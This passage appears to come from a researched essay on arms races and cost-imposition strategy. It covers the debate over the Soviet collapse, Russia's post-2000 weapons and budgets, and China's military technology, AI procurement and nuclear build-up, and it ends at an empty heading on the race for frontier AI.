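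English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, accused the two political scientists of giving too much weight to material causes. He accepted that economic decline was necessary for reform but denied that it was enough. Many leaders, he wrote, were "largely content to muddle through indefinitely". He thought Gorbachev had intended radical change from the start and had used the economy to win over conservatives. Men like Yazov went along with him to protect their careers.

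English also found what he took to be an alternative policy. General Gareev recalled that in Brezhnev's time he and the head of the General Staff had wanted to drop expensive allies in the developing world, stay out of a costly war in Afghanistan and stop matching American weapons one for one. These hard-liners wanted to refuse part of the race while continuing the Cold War.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that Gareev's plan was itself a retreat, since he wanted a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers. He also wanted a crash programme in military electronics, although by Gorbachev's figures the armed forces already took 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science. Brooks and Wohlforth added that they had never thought decline made retreat inevitable, only the most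 likely choice.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. English better explains why the Soviet retreat was so peaceful and went so far, since a worried but conventional leader could have made smaller cuts and demanded more in return. Brooks and Wohlforth better explain why so few powerful people tried to stop it.

Neither account depends on Reagan's build-up having exhausted the Soviet Union. The decline that Brooks and Wohlforth describe began well before 1981. American technology added to the pressure, but largely because of what Soviet leaders expected it to cost them in future. When Gorbachev told the Politburo in 1986 that another round of the arms race would be beyond the country's strength, he was arguing for staying out of that round. American planners could fairly count that as a success in dissuading the Soviet Union from racing, but not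 in luring it into exhausting itself.

### Lebow and Stein's case against the build-up

In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that Soviet military spending had hardly responded to American spending. By the CIA's revised estimates, it took a roughly constant share of Soviet output through the 1980s. Lebow and Stein thought SDI had at most shifted some money within the Soviet military budget.

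Lebow and Stein attributed the high spending to domestic politics. Brezhnev depended on the support of the armed forces and heavy industry, and he ignored officials who warned him in the 1970s that the military was taking too much. The generals used American weapons to argue for the money, but they would have asked for it anyway. Lebow and Stein concluded that the American build-up had probably prolonged the Cold War, because it made accommodation harder for a Soviet leader who already wanted to pursue it.

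They also pointed out that Gorbachev did not cut military spending until 1989. If the arms race had been bankrupting the Soviet Union, they reasoned, he should have cut spending as soon as relations with Washington improved. This argument is weaker, because a government can be in serious financial trouble for years before it acts. Soviet factories worked to five-year plans, the arms industry fought to keep its orders, and Gorbachev at first believed that growth would pay for everything.

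Their account of what drove Soviet spending is more persuasive, because it explains why spending was high under Brezhnev in the 1970s, when relations with Washington were better and American military budgets were falling after Vietnam. It also agrees with Podvig's finding, from the records on missile defence, that the design bureaus used SDI to promote projects they already had.

The historian Melvyn Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that Reagan's empathy and willingness to talk to Soviet leaders did more to help end the Cold War than his military build-up. On this view, Gorbachev could risk making military cuts because he came to trust that Reagan would not exploit them.

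### Why the lesson spread

The evidence suggests that military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet Union and narrowed Gorbachev's choices. It does not show that the United States created that burden, and Reagan could have added only a small part of it. Nobody has yet shown how much more Soviet leaders spent because of American programmes, or that the extra spending did serious harm.

Even the American plans fit poorly with the claim that the United States meant to exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race. Inside Story reports that people who favour a tough policy towards China cite two of Reagan's secret directives, since declassified, as proof that he had a strategy to defeat the Soviet Union. One of them, National Security Decision Directive 32 of May 1982, did aim to make Moscow bear the consequences of its economic failings. But it also listed restraint in Soviet military spending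 among its goals, whereas a government trying to make a rival overspend would want the opposite.

The bankruptcy theory has survived partly because it suits both American supporters of high military budgets, who can claim a victory without a war, and former Soviet officials, who can blame an enemy for their own decisions. Masliukov, for example, who had run both the state planning agency and the commission overseeing the arms industry, wrote of "the arms race that was imposed on us". Vladimir Putin and Chinese military writers have since cited the Soviet example as a reason to avoid a costly race.

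A government may act on a mistaken view of history and never find out that it was wrong. General Wesley Clark, a former NATO commander, thought this had happened in Washington. According to The Nation's *Cold War to Star Wars*, he argued that officials who credited military pressure with the Soviet collapse came to expect that force would bring democracy to the Middle East, and so led the United States into Iraq.

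Drawing the wrong conclusion about Reagan may do less damage to a government that fears being drawn into a race. Excessive military spending is harmful whether or not a foreign enemy encouraged it, so the government's leader may still adopt a sensible budget. But the Soviet Union's own generals, ministries and arms factories drove its heaviest spending, and a leader looking for an American trap may not think to refuse them.

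## Russia's stated refusal of a costly arms race since 2000

Vladimir Putin is more open than any other leader today in accusing the West of setting a spending trap. In his annual address to the Russian parliament on 29 February 2024, he said the West was trying to "wear us down" with an arms race, repeating a "trick" it had played on the Soviet Union in the 1980s, according to the Bangkok Post. He put Soviet military spending in that decade at 13 percent of output, which is within the range of serious estimates. He called for "maximising the return on each ruble of our defence spending," according to the official English text, part of which a German journal reprinted as *Der sogenannte Westen will ein abhängiges, schrumpfendes und sterbendes Russland* (Putin 2024).

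Putin had warned against a costly arms race for years, but he had not always blamed the West for the Soviet one. The Washington Times (2006) reported that in his May 2006 address he promised to strengthen Russia's forces without repeating "the mistakes of the Soviet Union and of the Cold War". According to RFE/RL, he meant overspending on the military at the expense of the rest of the economy. He said Russia's response would rest on "intellectual advantage", as quoted in *Putin takes swipe at hungry America's 'Comrade Wolf'* (2006). In December 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea, he said he was not interested in a "long-term arms race" with the West, WGBH (2014) reported.

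In 2006 Putin blamed Soviet exhaustion on Moscow's own mistake, but by 2024 he was blaming the West. The later account suited a wartime leader two weeks before a presidential election. *Consolidating for victory* (2024), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, identifies the consolidation of Russian society as the main theme of the 2024 speech. Historians cannot tell how far Putin believes what he says, because they have no minutes of his private meetings like those that record Gorbachev's suspicions.

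### RAND's study of how to strain Russia

Russian officials can point to an American document that seems to support the accusation. In *Extending Russia*, a RAND study for the US Army, Dobbins, Cohen and colleagues (2019) examined nonviolent ways to strain Russia's military, its economy or its government's political standing. They rated each option by its likely success, benefits, costs and risks. Producing more American oil and gas and tightening sanctions were rated well. They thought sending more weapons to Ukraine would exploit Russia's greatest weakness abroad but might provoke a much wider war.

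After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian officials and state media cited the study as proof that Washington had planned to exhaust their country. RAND added a notice to the study's web page saying that Russian entities and supporters of the invasion had mischaracterised the research.

The study shows that part of the US Army was interested in cost imposition, but armies commission research on many policies that their governments never adopt. A summary of the study, *Overextending and Unbalancing Russia*, concluded that in most cases "extending Russia for its own sake" was not a good enough reason to act, partly because the United States would also have to divert money from other uses.

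RAND also rejected the measure that Putin complains about most, adding missile defences in Europe. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, RAND expected these to cost the United States more than Russia. It reached the same conclusion about putting intermediate-range missiles there. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2019 from the treaty banning such missiles, so it was evidently not following RAND's recommendations.

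### Weapons meant to get round missile defence

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began to deploy a small national missile defence, which it said was meant to counter countries such as North Korea. Putin responded in March 2018 by presenting new weapons that he said no defence could stop. According to the state news agency TASS, he said that those who had fuelled an arms race for fifteen years had failed to restrain Russia.

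Like Gorbachev's government in 1987, Putin chose an asymmetric response over a nationwide missile defence. One of the new weapons, Avangard, descends from the gliding warhead that Soviet engineers proposed as an answer to SDI.

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) describe how far the four main long-range systems have progressed.

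| Weapon | How it would avoid a defence | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | Carries many warheads and decoys, and can approach over the South Pole | Second successful flight in May; possibly in a silo since June |
| Avangard, a gliding warhead | Manoeuvres on its way to the target | Deployed on a few older missiles |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low for thousands of kilometres | In testing; launch site unfinished in March |
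| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels under water | Tested in October 2025; not thought operational in March |

Russia hardly needs these weapons to defeat the present American system, which has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on long-range missiles. If every interceptor destroyed one warhead, the defence would stop less than 3 percent of them.

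Russia's position would be weaker if the United States struck first. If an American attack destroyed nine-tenths of those warheads before launch, the same 44 interceptors could stop more than a quarter of the remaining 160, though about 116 would still get through. A much larger defence could change the result, and Kristensen and colleagues report that Russian leaders have long believed that American missile defence is a real future risk to their ability to retaliate.

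Russian leaders had other motives too. Kristensen and colleagues mention national prestige, the weakness of Russia's conventional forces and a desire to keep up with the American arsenal. Putin acknowledged the last of these in his 2018 state of the nation address, when he said that Russian military power preserved "strategic parity" (Truthdig, *Read and Watch Vladimir Putin’s Russia State of the Nation Address*). By insisting on parity, Russia stayed in the nuclear race. Starchak (2026) goes further in *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization*, arguing that Putin's main aim was to gain an advantage over the West and that this made an arms race inevitable.

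### Failures and unknown costs

Russia originally planned to introduce the Sarmat missile in 2018. *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Putin later promised it by the end of 2022, officials declared it ready for combat duty in September 2023, and in May 2026 Moscow promised it by the end of that year. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, in Arms Control Today, reports two successful flights, in April 2022 and May 2026, and at least three failures in between, including one in 2024 that wrecked the test silo.

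The Sarmat missile may now be entering service anyway. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, describes a June 2026 satellite image of a silo at Uzhur in Siberia. It shows a loading vehicle with its platform raised and no missile section attached, and a crane of a type Russian crews have used to install warheads. The International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks the crew may already have loaded a Sarmat, though the missile is not visible. Even an unreliable missile may deter an attack, since an enemy cannot count on it to fail.

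Burevestnik has a worse record. Cole cites the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, which counted at least thirteen tests since 2016, only two of them partly successful. In 2019 five scientists and two soldiers died while trying to recover one of the missiles from the sea. A test in October 2025 appears to have been the first successful long flight. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that both aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests were at its Arctic test site in August 2026, a possible sign of another launch.

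No reliable figure for the total cost is public. Starchak reports that the factory building Sarmat received 18 billion roubles for the programme in 2015 (roughly $300 million at the time). The factory was supposed to finish modernising its production lines by 2019 but still had not done so in early 2026. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, found a 2025 contract worth 956 million roubles (about $12.7 million) for some of the missile's components. These figures cover only parts of the programme, and the Russian government may not have a firm total either. Leaked documents described by The Insider suggest that Sarmat's designers tried to agree prices with their suppliers only in 2025, three years after the first shipment. The documents also indicate that Russia had too few special railway wagons to move the missile.

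No one can therefore calculate a cost-exchange ratio or confirm that the new weapons were the cheap option. Poseidon looks especially expensive, because Russia plans to build four special submarines to carry it, and one of them took eleven years. Sarmat is a more ordinary purchase, because it replaces a Soviet missile made in Ukraine. The Ukrainian engineers cut their ties with Russia in 2014, so Moscow would have needed a successor even if the United States had never built an interceptor.

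An American planner could see these weapons as a success for cost imposition. War on the Rocks noted that believers in competitive strategies would probably take Putin's boasts as evidence that American defence spending was provoking "exorbitant self-defeating responses". If simpler missiles and decoys would have worked as well, Putin may have overspent despite promising not to. But the United States would then have drained Russia's resources by accident, as it had with Buran, since nobody has produced an American plan to provoke Russia into building a nuclear-powered torpedo.

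The weapons also helped expand the arms race that Putin said he wanted to avoid. According to Kristensen and colleagues, concern about Russia's nuclear programmes and its threats during the Ukraine war contributed to higher military spending in the West and to decisions by the United States, Britain and France to increase their nuclear arsenals.

### The military budget

Putin's warnings have stayed much the same while Russian military spending has changed a great deal. SIPRI estimates that this spending was between 3 and 4 percent of GDP for most of the 2000s. It rose above 5 percent in 2016, partly because the government paid off arms manufacturers' debts, and was about 4 percent in 2021. Cooper (2026), in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, puts it at 7.5 percent in 2025, or about 16 trillion roubles. The government planned to spend about a third of that year's federal budget on national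 defence, according to the Associated Press (*Russia to spend a third of its budget on defense*, 2024).

In May 2024 Putin told military commanders that defence and security would take about 8.7 percent of Russia's output that year, less than the Soviet 13 percent but "still a considerable sum", according to bne IntelliNews' *“Guns and butter” are both important, Putin tells military commanders*. He said the growth of defence spending was one reason he had just made an economist, Andrei Belousov, defence minister.

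Most of the increase in Russia's military spending since 2022 has gone on fighting in Ukraine, including soldiers' pay and recruitment bonuses, payments to the families of the dead, shells, drones and repaired tanks. The increase therefore does not show that the West has drawn Russia into a technology race. Russia started the war and could end most of this spending by stopping it. Western governments have imposed costs on Russia by arming Ukraine, and in April 2022 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said he wanted to see Russia "weakened". But the United States did not lure Russia into invading by publicising a weapon.

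The war in Ukraine may have slowed Russia's nuclear modernisation. Russia says it has replaced about 90 percent of its Soviet-era ICBMs, a share that has barely changed since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that factories may have given priority to weapons for the war. Growth in total military spending, adjusted for inflation, also slowed, from 38 percent in 2024 to 6.1 percent in 2025. Cooper links this slowdown to an overheated economy and growing pressure on the budget, which would restrain any government, whatever it thought of Western intentions.

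Before the war, Russia could not have matched American defence spending. Putin said in 2006 that the American defence budget was 25 times the size of Russia's. Russia was spending about 3 percent of its output on defence, so matching the United States would have taken 75 percent. That is enough to explain why it did not try, whether or not its leaders suspected a trap. But oil revenue was high, and Russia could have afforded to spend perhaps twice as much on defence as it did. The government chose to repay foreign debt and build up reserves instead, which makes the 2000s the strongest case for a Russian refusal to race.

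Russia's restraint depended more on who was winning the argument over the budget than on fear of the West. In 2010 the government adopted a ten-year plan to spend about 20 trillion roubles (then around $650 billion) on weapons. Alexei Kudrin, the finance minister who had built up the country's reserves, objected to the increase in military spending and lost his job in September 2011. Putin warned against repeating Soviet overspending both before the government adopted the plan and while it was carrying the plan out.

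### Artificial intelligence

Putin has never described AI as a trap. In September 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", but added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. In November 2025 he said that Russia needed its own language models and could not depend on foreign ones, and called for a national task force to promote the technology.

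Russia lacks the computing power to act on that ambition. A revised national strategy of February 2024 set a target of 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. That target equals the capacity of between 1,000 and 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on how precise the calculations are. The American company xAI installed 100,000 of those chips at a single site in 2024. Russia's best-known developers, the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, train language models, but neither competes in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Some Russian firms start from Chinese models that anyone can download.

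Russia has concentrated its military use of AI on the battlefield. Target-recognition software lets a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator, and it can run on a small computer inside the drone. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding Nvidia's miniature computers in Russian drones, despite Western export controls. The software addresses an immediate problem in Ukraine at a cost Russia can afford, but it does not replace frontier models, and Russian leaders have not claimed that it does.

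Russia's position in AI mainly reflects inability rather than a choice not to compete. Russian companies bought advanced American chips while they could. In 2021 Yandex used about 1,600 of them to build a supercomputer that ranked nineteenth in the world. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia the following year, after the invasion of Ukraine, and many Russian programmers emigrated. Even before then, Russian firms had far less money to invest than their American and Chinese rivals, so if the export controls were lifted, Russia would probably buy more chips but still not catch up.

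## The Chinese military's answer to American technology programmes, 1986–2026

Reagan's missile defence programme alarmed Beijing as well as Moscow. China had only a little over 200 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, so it had more to fear than the Soviet Union from an imperfect American shield. But China was also far poorer, and its leaders responded with a modest research programme instead of building their own shield or a much larger arsenal.

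### The 863 Programme

On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader. Wang Daheng was an expert on optics, Wang Ganchang on nuclear physics, Yang Jiachi on satellite control and Chen Fangyun on radio electronics. They pointed to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and to Eureka, a European research programme launched the year before. They urged the government to keep up with the most important foreign technologies, arguing that China would not be able to buy the best of them abroad. Deng approved the proposal two days later, and the programme was named 863 after the year and month of the letter.

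According to later Chinese accounts, some officials thought the country was too poor for such research and should back projects that would produce results quickly. Those involved also disagreed about whether military or civilian needs should come first. Deng wanted the programme to serve both, with priority for civilian uses. The final plan covered seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Only space and lasers were obviously connected with missile defence. The computing and automation projects included intelligent computers and robots, so the state was already funding some AI research in the 1980s.

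The government promised 10 billion yuan over fifteen years, or about $2.9 billion at the 1986 exchange rate. That came to roughly $190 million a year, while Reagan's planners wanted $5 billion a year for SDI. The annual sum was small by Chinese standards too, at about 3 percent of the official defence budget.

China's refusal to race in missile defence can be explained without assuming that it saw the American programme as a trap. The four scientists warned about falling behind, not about an American plot to make China overspend. Deng had already concluded that a world war was unlikely, and in 1985 he announced a cut of a million soldiers so that the country could concentrate on economic growth. China also could not have afforded its own SDI.

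### Fan's case for avoiding the trap

By 2014 China could threaten American bases and aircraft carriers in the western Pacific with large numbers of accurate missiles. That November the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore the American military lead. The name refers to two earlier occasions when the United States used technology to make up for a rival's larger forces. *The Gathering Pacific Storm* (Cheung and Mahnken, 2018) identifies the first as Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons and the second as the precision weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft of the 1970s.

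This time the Pentagon focused mainly on AI and autonomous machines. It wanted software that could give early warning of an attack, helmets that would combine data from many sensors for a pilot, and crewed aircraft that could work with drones. It also wanted weapons that would keep working when an enemy jammed their satellite navigation.

Chinese specialists studied the US Third Offset Strategy closely, and some doubted that it would succeed. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, lists an article with the question "hope or fantasy" in its title. Two Chinese air force academics, Wang Peng and Shao Dan, thought that the strategy would need wide support in Washington because of its cost, and that technology now spread too easily for any lead to last.

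Fan, the retired senior colonel who sorted this commentary into three readings (a trap, a hoax and a real bid for superiority), expected China to stay out of a trap, partly because of the Soviet example. He thought the second offset strategy had contributed to the collapse of the Soviet economy, and that China and Russia had learned not to "follow the track of the overturned cart". The evidence that the strategy contributed to the collapse is weak.

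Fan also thought the strategy suited the 1970s better than the 2010s. The Soviet economy had been about half the size of America's, while China's was already about two-thirds. To burden the Soviet economy more than its own, Washington had needed to provoke more than 50 cents of Soviet spending for each dollar it spent. Against China it would need more than 67 cents, and the figure would rise as China grew. The Pentagon could also lose nearly $1 trillion over ten years to automatic budget cuts.

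China's technological weakness was another reason to be careful. According to Fan, China trailed the United States in more than 20 of 33 industrial sectors and was 20 to 30 years behind in semiconductors and some other core technologies. If China had tried to match every American project, it would have been competing where America was strongest.

Fan therefore proposed that China develop the technologies it needed most and let the Americans go their own way. He called this asymmetric, but it sounds more like selective matching. He wanted to narrow the gap between the two armed forces, and he expected China to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare, all of which appear in his own description of American strengths and priorities.

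Fan's account is good evidence that some Chinese military specialists believed the American programmes were meant to exhaust China, but not that this belief influenced the budget. He did not say how many writers held it, and he favoured a different reading himself. He published in English, through an American research project that received US Army funding. A Chinese officer who wanted to discourage the Pentagon would have had good reason to tell that audience that China would not be drawn into a race.

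### The drive for intelligentised warfare

Chinese military planners divide modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gives the forces modern machines, informatisation connects them through networks, and intelligentisation adds AI and other new technologies. President Xi Jinping has told the military to speed up intelligentisation. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a former senior official of the commission that runs the armed forces, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*.

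Most published Chinese writing on military AI favours joining the race. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers and academics. Interest in the subject was low before 2015, then grew quickly after two shocks, the Third Offset Strategy and the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion of the board game Go. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, usually as a model to copy or a standard to reach.

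Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, argued that a country could catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment and in informatisation by working at it long enough. But with intelligentisation, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

Few writers in the study urged caution. Two who did, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption of AI might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". They feared that the technology would disappoint, not that Washington was using it to trap China. The sample may exaggerate the enthusiasm, since it includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who think a technology is a distraction write about it less often. But if fear of a trap had been guiding Chinese policy, more writers should have mentioned it in a debate of this size.

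Fear of an arms race has not led Chinese scholars to recommend restraint either. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on how American military AI affects strategic stability, argue that the American programme could set off such a race. They want international rules to limit the danger, but they also want China to build better chips, algorithms and command systems to counter American forces.

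The Chinese military has been buying AI as well as writing about it. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. It published 1,039 of them between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

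The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. If China spends $300 billion a year on its armed forces, this total is less than 0.1 percent of two years' spending. The true total must be higher, because the collection leaves out secret contracts and many notices did not include a price.

The military's requests to suppliers suggest that it was trying out many ideas cheaply. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) reviewed more than 9,000 requests from the same two years and found no major weapons among them. Most had modest budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. The military asked for software to find American ships and submarines, interfere with satellites and help officers choose targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more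 than 200 miles. The requests do not show whether any of these systems worked or entered service.

A government might buy AI this way, through thousands of small experiments instead of one enormous programme, because it feared a trap or because it was unsure which uses would work. Small first orders can also lead to large ones. In September 2025 the military put ground, air and underwater drones at the centre of a parade in Beijing, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

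Official figures put China's defence spending below 1.5 percent of output since before the Third Offset Strategy, which shows neither a rush to match the Americans nor a new effort to avoid doing so. In a fast-growing economy, spending can rise a great deal while its share of output stays steady. Chinese military spending rose by at least 620 percent after inflation between 1996 and 2015, according to CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019).

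CNAS, a Washington research centre, argues that China had been following its own offset strategy since the 1990s. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 showed Chinese officers what precision weapons could do. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, and China could not track them. China then bought long-range missiles to keep American forces at a distance and looked for ways to disable their communications. Chinese strategists do not describe their policy as an offset strategy, and CNAS inferred it largely from what China bought. Robert Work, who co-wrote the study, had led the Third Offset Strategy at the Pentagon, so he may have been inclined to see a similar plan in China. Still, the purchases show that China was competing with American military technology long before Hagel announced that strategy.

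The suspicion that American technology programmes were meant to exhaust China seems to have restrained its military very little. It may have discouraged some officers from copying particular American weapons, but the military is not known to have cancelled or reduced any AI project because of it. China's response outlasted the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon dropped that name after the Trump administration took office in 2017, while China's investment in military AI continued to grow.

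### Fooling an opponent's AI

The Chinese military is also preparing to make American AI less useful. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, published in November 2025, describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in northern China. One side used AI to help find the other's artillery, then opened fire. Many of its targets were decoys, and firing on them revealed its own positions. That side had lost more than half of its artillery units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

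Chinese military writers divide an enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. Soldiers can corrupt the data by changing how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or by feeding false examples into the enemy's training data. They can attack the algorithms with inputs that exploit known weaknesses, such as movements that do not fit the patterns a system has learned. They can flood the battlefield with electronic noise to tie up computing power, or strike data centres.

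Chinese companies sell decoys, including inflatable copies of radar vehicles with moving parts. The Chinese military also trains its people to tell real targets from false ones. In August 2023 a drone regiment added decoys to its exercises, and in April 2025 the military's newspaper warned commanders against relying too much on their machines.

The value of a decoy depends on its price, the price of the missile it might draw, and how often it draws one. The Chinese military has not published what it pays for decoys, but suppose each costs $20,000 and an enemy missile costs $1 million. The decoys are then worth their cost if more than one in fifty draws a missile. If better software lets the enemy ignore 99 out of 100, China spends $2 million on decoys to waste one $1 million missile.

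Cheap drones can do the same job, and are harder to ignore because some may be armed. In Ukraine, some missiles that can shoot down a Shahed-type drone cost at least 80 times as much as the drone. China has a large drone industry and many old aircraft to convert. In September 2025 its air force displayed a pilotless version of the J-6, a fighter based on a 1950s Soviet design. A wave of such aircraft could use up a defender's missiles before more modern aircraft arrived. China has already paid for the airframes, though not for converting and maintaining them.

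The United States would bear most of these costs only in a war. In peacetime, the threat of deception could still make the Pentagon spend more on testing its AI and training people to notice its mistakes. This is the closest China has come to an asymmetric response, but the Chinese military is paying for it in addition to its own AI rather than instead of it.

### Nuclear restraint and its end

China's nuclear arsenal is a longer test of whether a stated refusal to race will last. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades its officials said it would keep only the minimum it needed for its security and would not enter a nuclear arms race. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 warheads, about 280 times as many as China.

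Independent researchers estimate the size of the Chinese arsenal from satellite images, government statements and what is known about its missiles. The figures from 2010 onwards are SIPRI's.

| Year | Estimated Chinese warheads |
|---|---|
| 1986 | about 220 |
| 2010 | about 240 |
| 2019 | about 290 |
| 2023 | about 410 |
| 2025 | about 600 |

In December 2025 the Pentagon put China's total for 2024 in the low 600s of nuclear warheads and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Part of the increase may reflect better information, but commercial satellite images leave little doubt that China is expanding its arsenal. In 2021 researchers found about 320 new missile silos under construction in northern and western China. The United States still has a much larger arsenal, with about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile.

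China's earlier nuclear restraint was real. Its economy grew roughly tenfold between 1990 and 2015 while its number of warheads barely changed, so poverty cannot explain why the arsenal stayed small in the later part of that period. Technical problems explain some of the delay, since China had few modern missiles that could reach the United States. But its leaders also thought that a small number of surviving weapons could deter an attack. If they were right, extra warheads would have been a waste whether or not Washington wanted China to build them.

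Chinese scholars usually explain the build-up by arguing that those few weapons might no longer survive an attack. Ding and Jiang argue that American AI could help find China's mobile missile launchers and submarines, and that better missile defences could stop whatever China managed to fire back. They present China's newer missiles as a way to protect its ability to retaliate.

There is some support for this explanation in the numbers. If an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of China's warheads, an arsenal of 240 would have 24 left, few enough for the 44 American long-range interceptors to stop if every interceptor worked. An arsenal of 600 would have 60 left, so at least 16 would get through. Interceptors often miss, but a cautious Chinese planner could not count on that.

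The timing fits less well with the idea that American missile defence drove China's nuclear buildup. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and had 44 interceptors by the end of 2017, but most of the growth in China's arsenal came after 2019. President Trump's plan for a much larger missile shield, announced in 2025, came too late to have started that growth. China may have needed years to develop suitable missiles, or its leaders may have had other motives. A larger arsenal could discourage the United States from threatening to use nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. Xi also seems to value the prestige. In December 2012, soon after taking power, he told the missile forces that they supported China's status as a major power.

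China's official explanation of its nuclear policy has hardly changed. In November 2025 a government policy paper repeated that the country kept its forces at the minimum level and did not take part in nuclear arms races. By then the arsenal had doubled in about six years. The promise of a minimum force allowed this growth because the minimum depends on what China thinks the United States can destroy. A promise not to race is therefore a poor guide to future spending, even when the government has kept it for decades.

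### American plans to make China overspend

Some American officers want to do what the Chinese trap theorists suspect. In its research agenda, Air University suggests that imposing costs on China could become "a guiding principle" for US Air Force spending. The agenda lists a 2026 thesis by Commander Andrea Bellavia, who proposes spreading American ships out and sending cheap unmanned decoys among them. China might then waste its most expensive long-range missiles on the decoys. The proposal closely resembles the Chinese plan for wasting American missiles.

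*Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (Ekman, 2015) examined the air contest between the United States and China and found that the United States was imposing costs in some areas and bearing them in others.

| Contest | Prices Ekman cited | His judgement in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese missiles against American air defences | About $800 million for one American missile defence battery | China had the advantage |
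| Chinese air defences against American bombers | $115 million for one S-300 anti-aircraft battery, plus $1 million per missile; over $100 billion for 80 to 100 new American bombers | America may have imposed costs in the past, but would find it hard to do so again |
| Fighters | Nearly $400 billion for the American F-35 programme | America was winning |

Ekman thought the United States was the target of cost imposition in the missile contest. China had more than 1,100 short-range missiles opposite Taiwan by the end of 2012, and by one estimate 60 to 200 of them could have put most of the island's fighter bases out of action. Protecting every important base with missile defences would have cost too much. He proposed cheaper measures, such as reinforced shelters, spare runways and equipment for quick repairs.

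Costs also favoured China in the bomber contest. The money for the new American bombers would have bought about 870 S-300 batteries, not counting their missiles. Ekman still thought China's earlier spending on air defence might count as an American success, because those weapons did not threaten the United States directly. But the Americans had bought most of their bombers for other purposes, so any success was largely accidental.

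Ekman's most hopeful example was fighter aircraft. Between 1995 and 2010 China retired 3,500 old aircraft and bought at least 649 modern or updated fighters, while the United States retired about 970 and bought 266. He expected China to spend heavily to catch up, partly because Russia had stopped selling it aircraft. He recommended that the United States buy enough F-35s to keep China investing in its own advanced fighters.

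China kept investing, but this did not clearly benefit the United States. Ekman had put China 15 to 20 years behind in fighter technology. By 2025 it had probably built more J-20 stealth fighters than the United States had F-22s, and two new Chinese combat aircraft designs had appeared in public in December 2024. If American aircraft encouraged this spending, they helped make China's air force more dangerous as well as more expensive.

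Other critics doubt that the United States can afford the contest. Hasik (2018) argued that a good strategy needs an "economical theory of victory", an explanation of how the country can win at a price it can bear. A writer in War on the Rocks questioned whether the American economy could support a technological arms race with China and whether allies could keep up. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned in *China Threat Inflation and America's Nonsensical Plans* (2022) that reckless military spending could destabilise both economies. It added that the timing was perfect for the defence industry, since the end of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had threatened its budgets.

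Supporters of cost imposition hope to strain the Chinese economy, but China is much better placed to bear the strain than the Soviet Union was. It could double its military spending from 1.5 percent of output to 3 percent and still spend a smaller share than the United States. In his fuller account of the Third Offset Strategy, a chapter in the book edited by Cheung and Mahnken, Fan warned that the strategy might fail to impose costs and instead turn a partner of the United States into an enemy.

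## China and the race to build the most capable AI, 2023–2026

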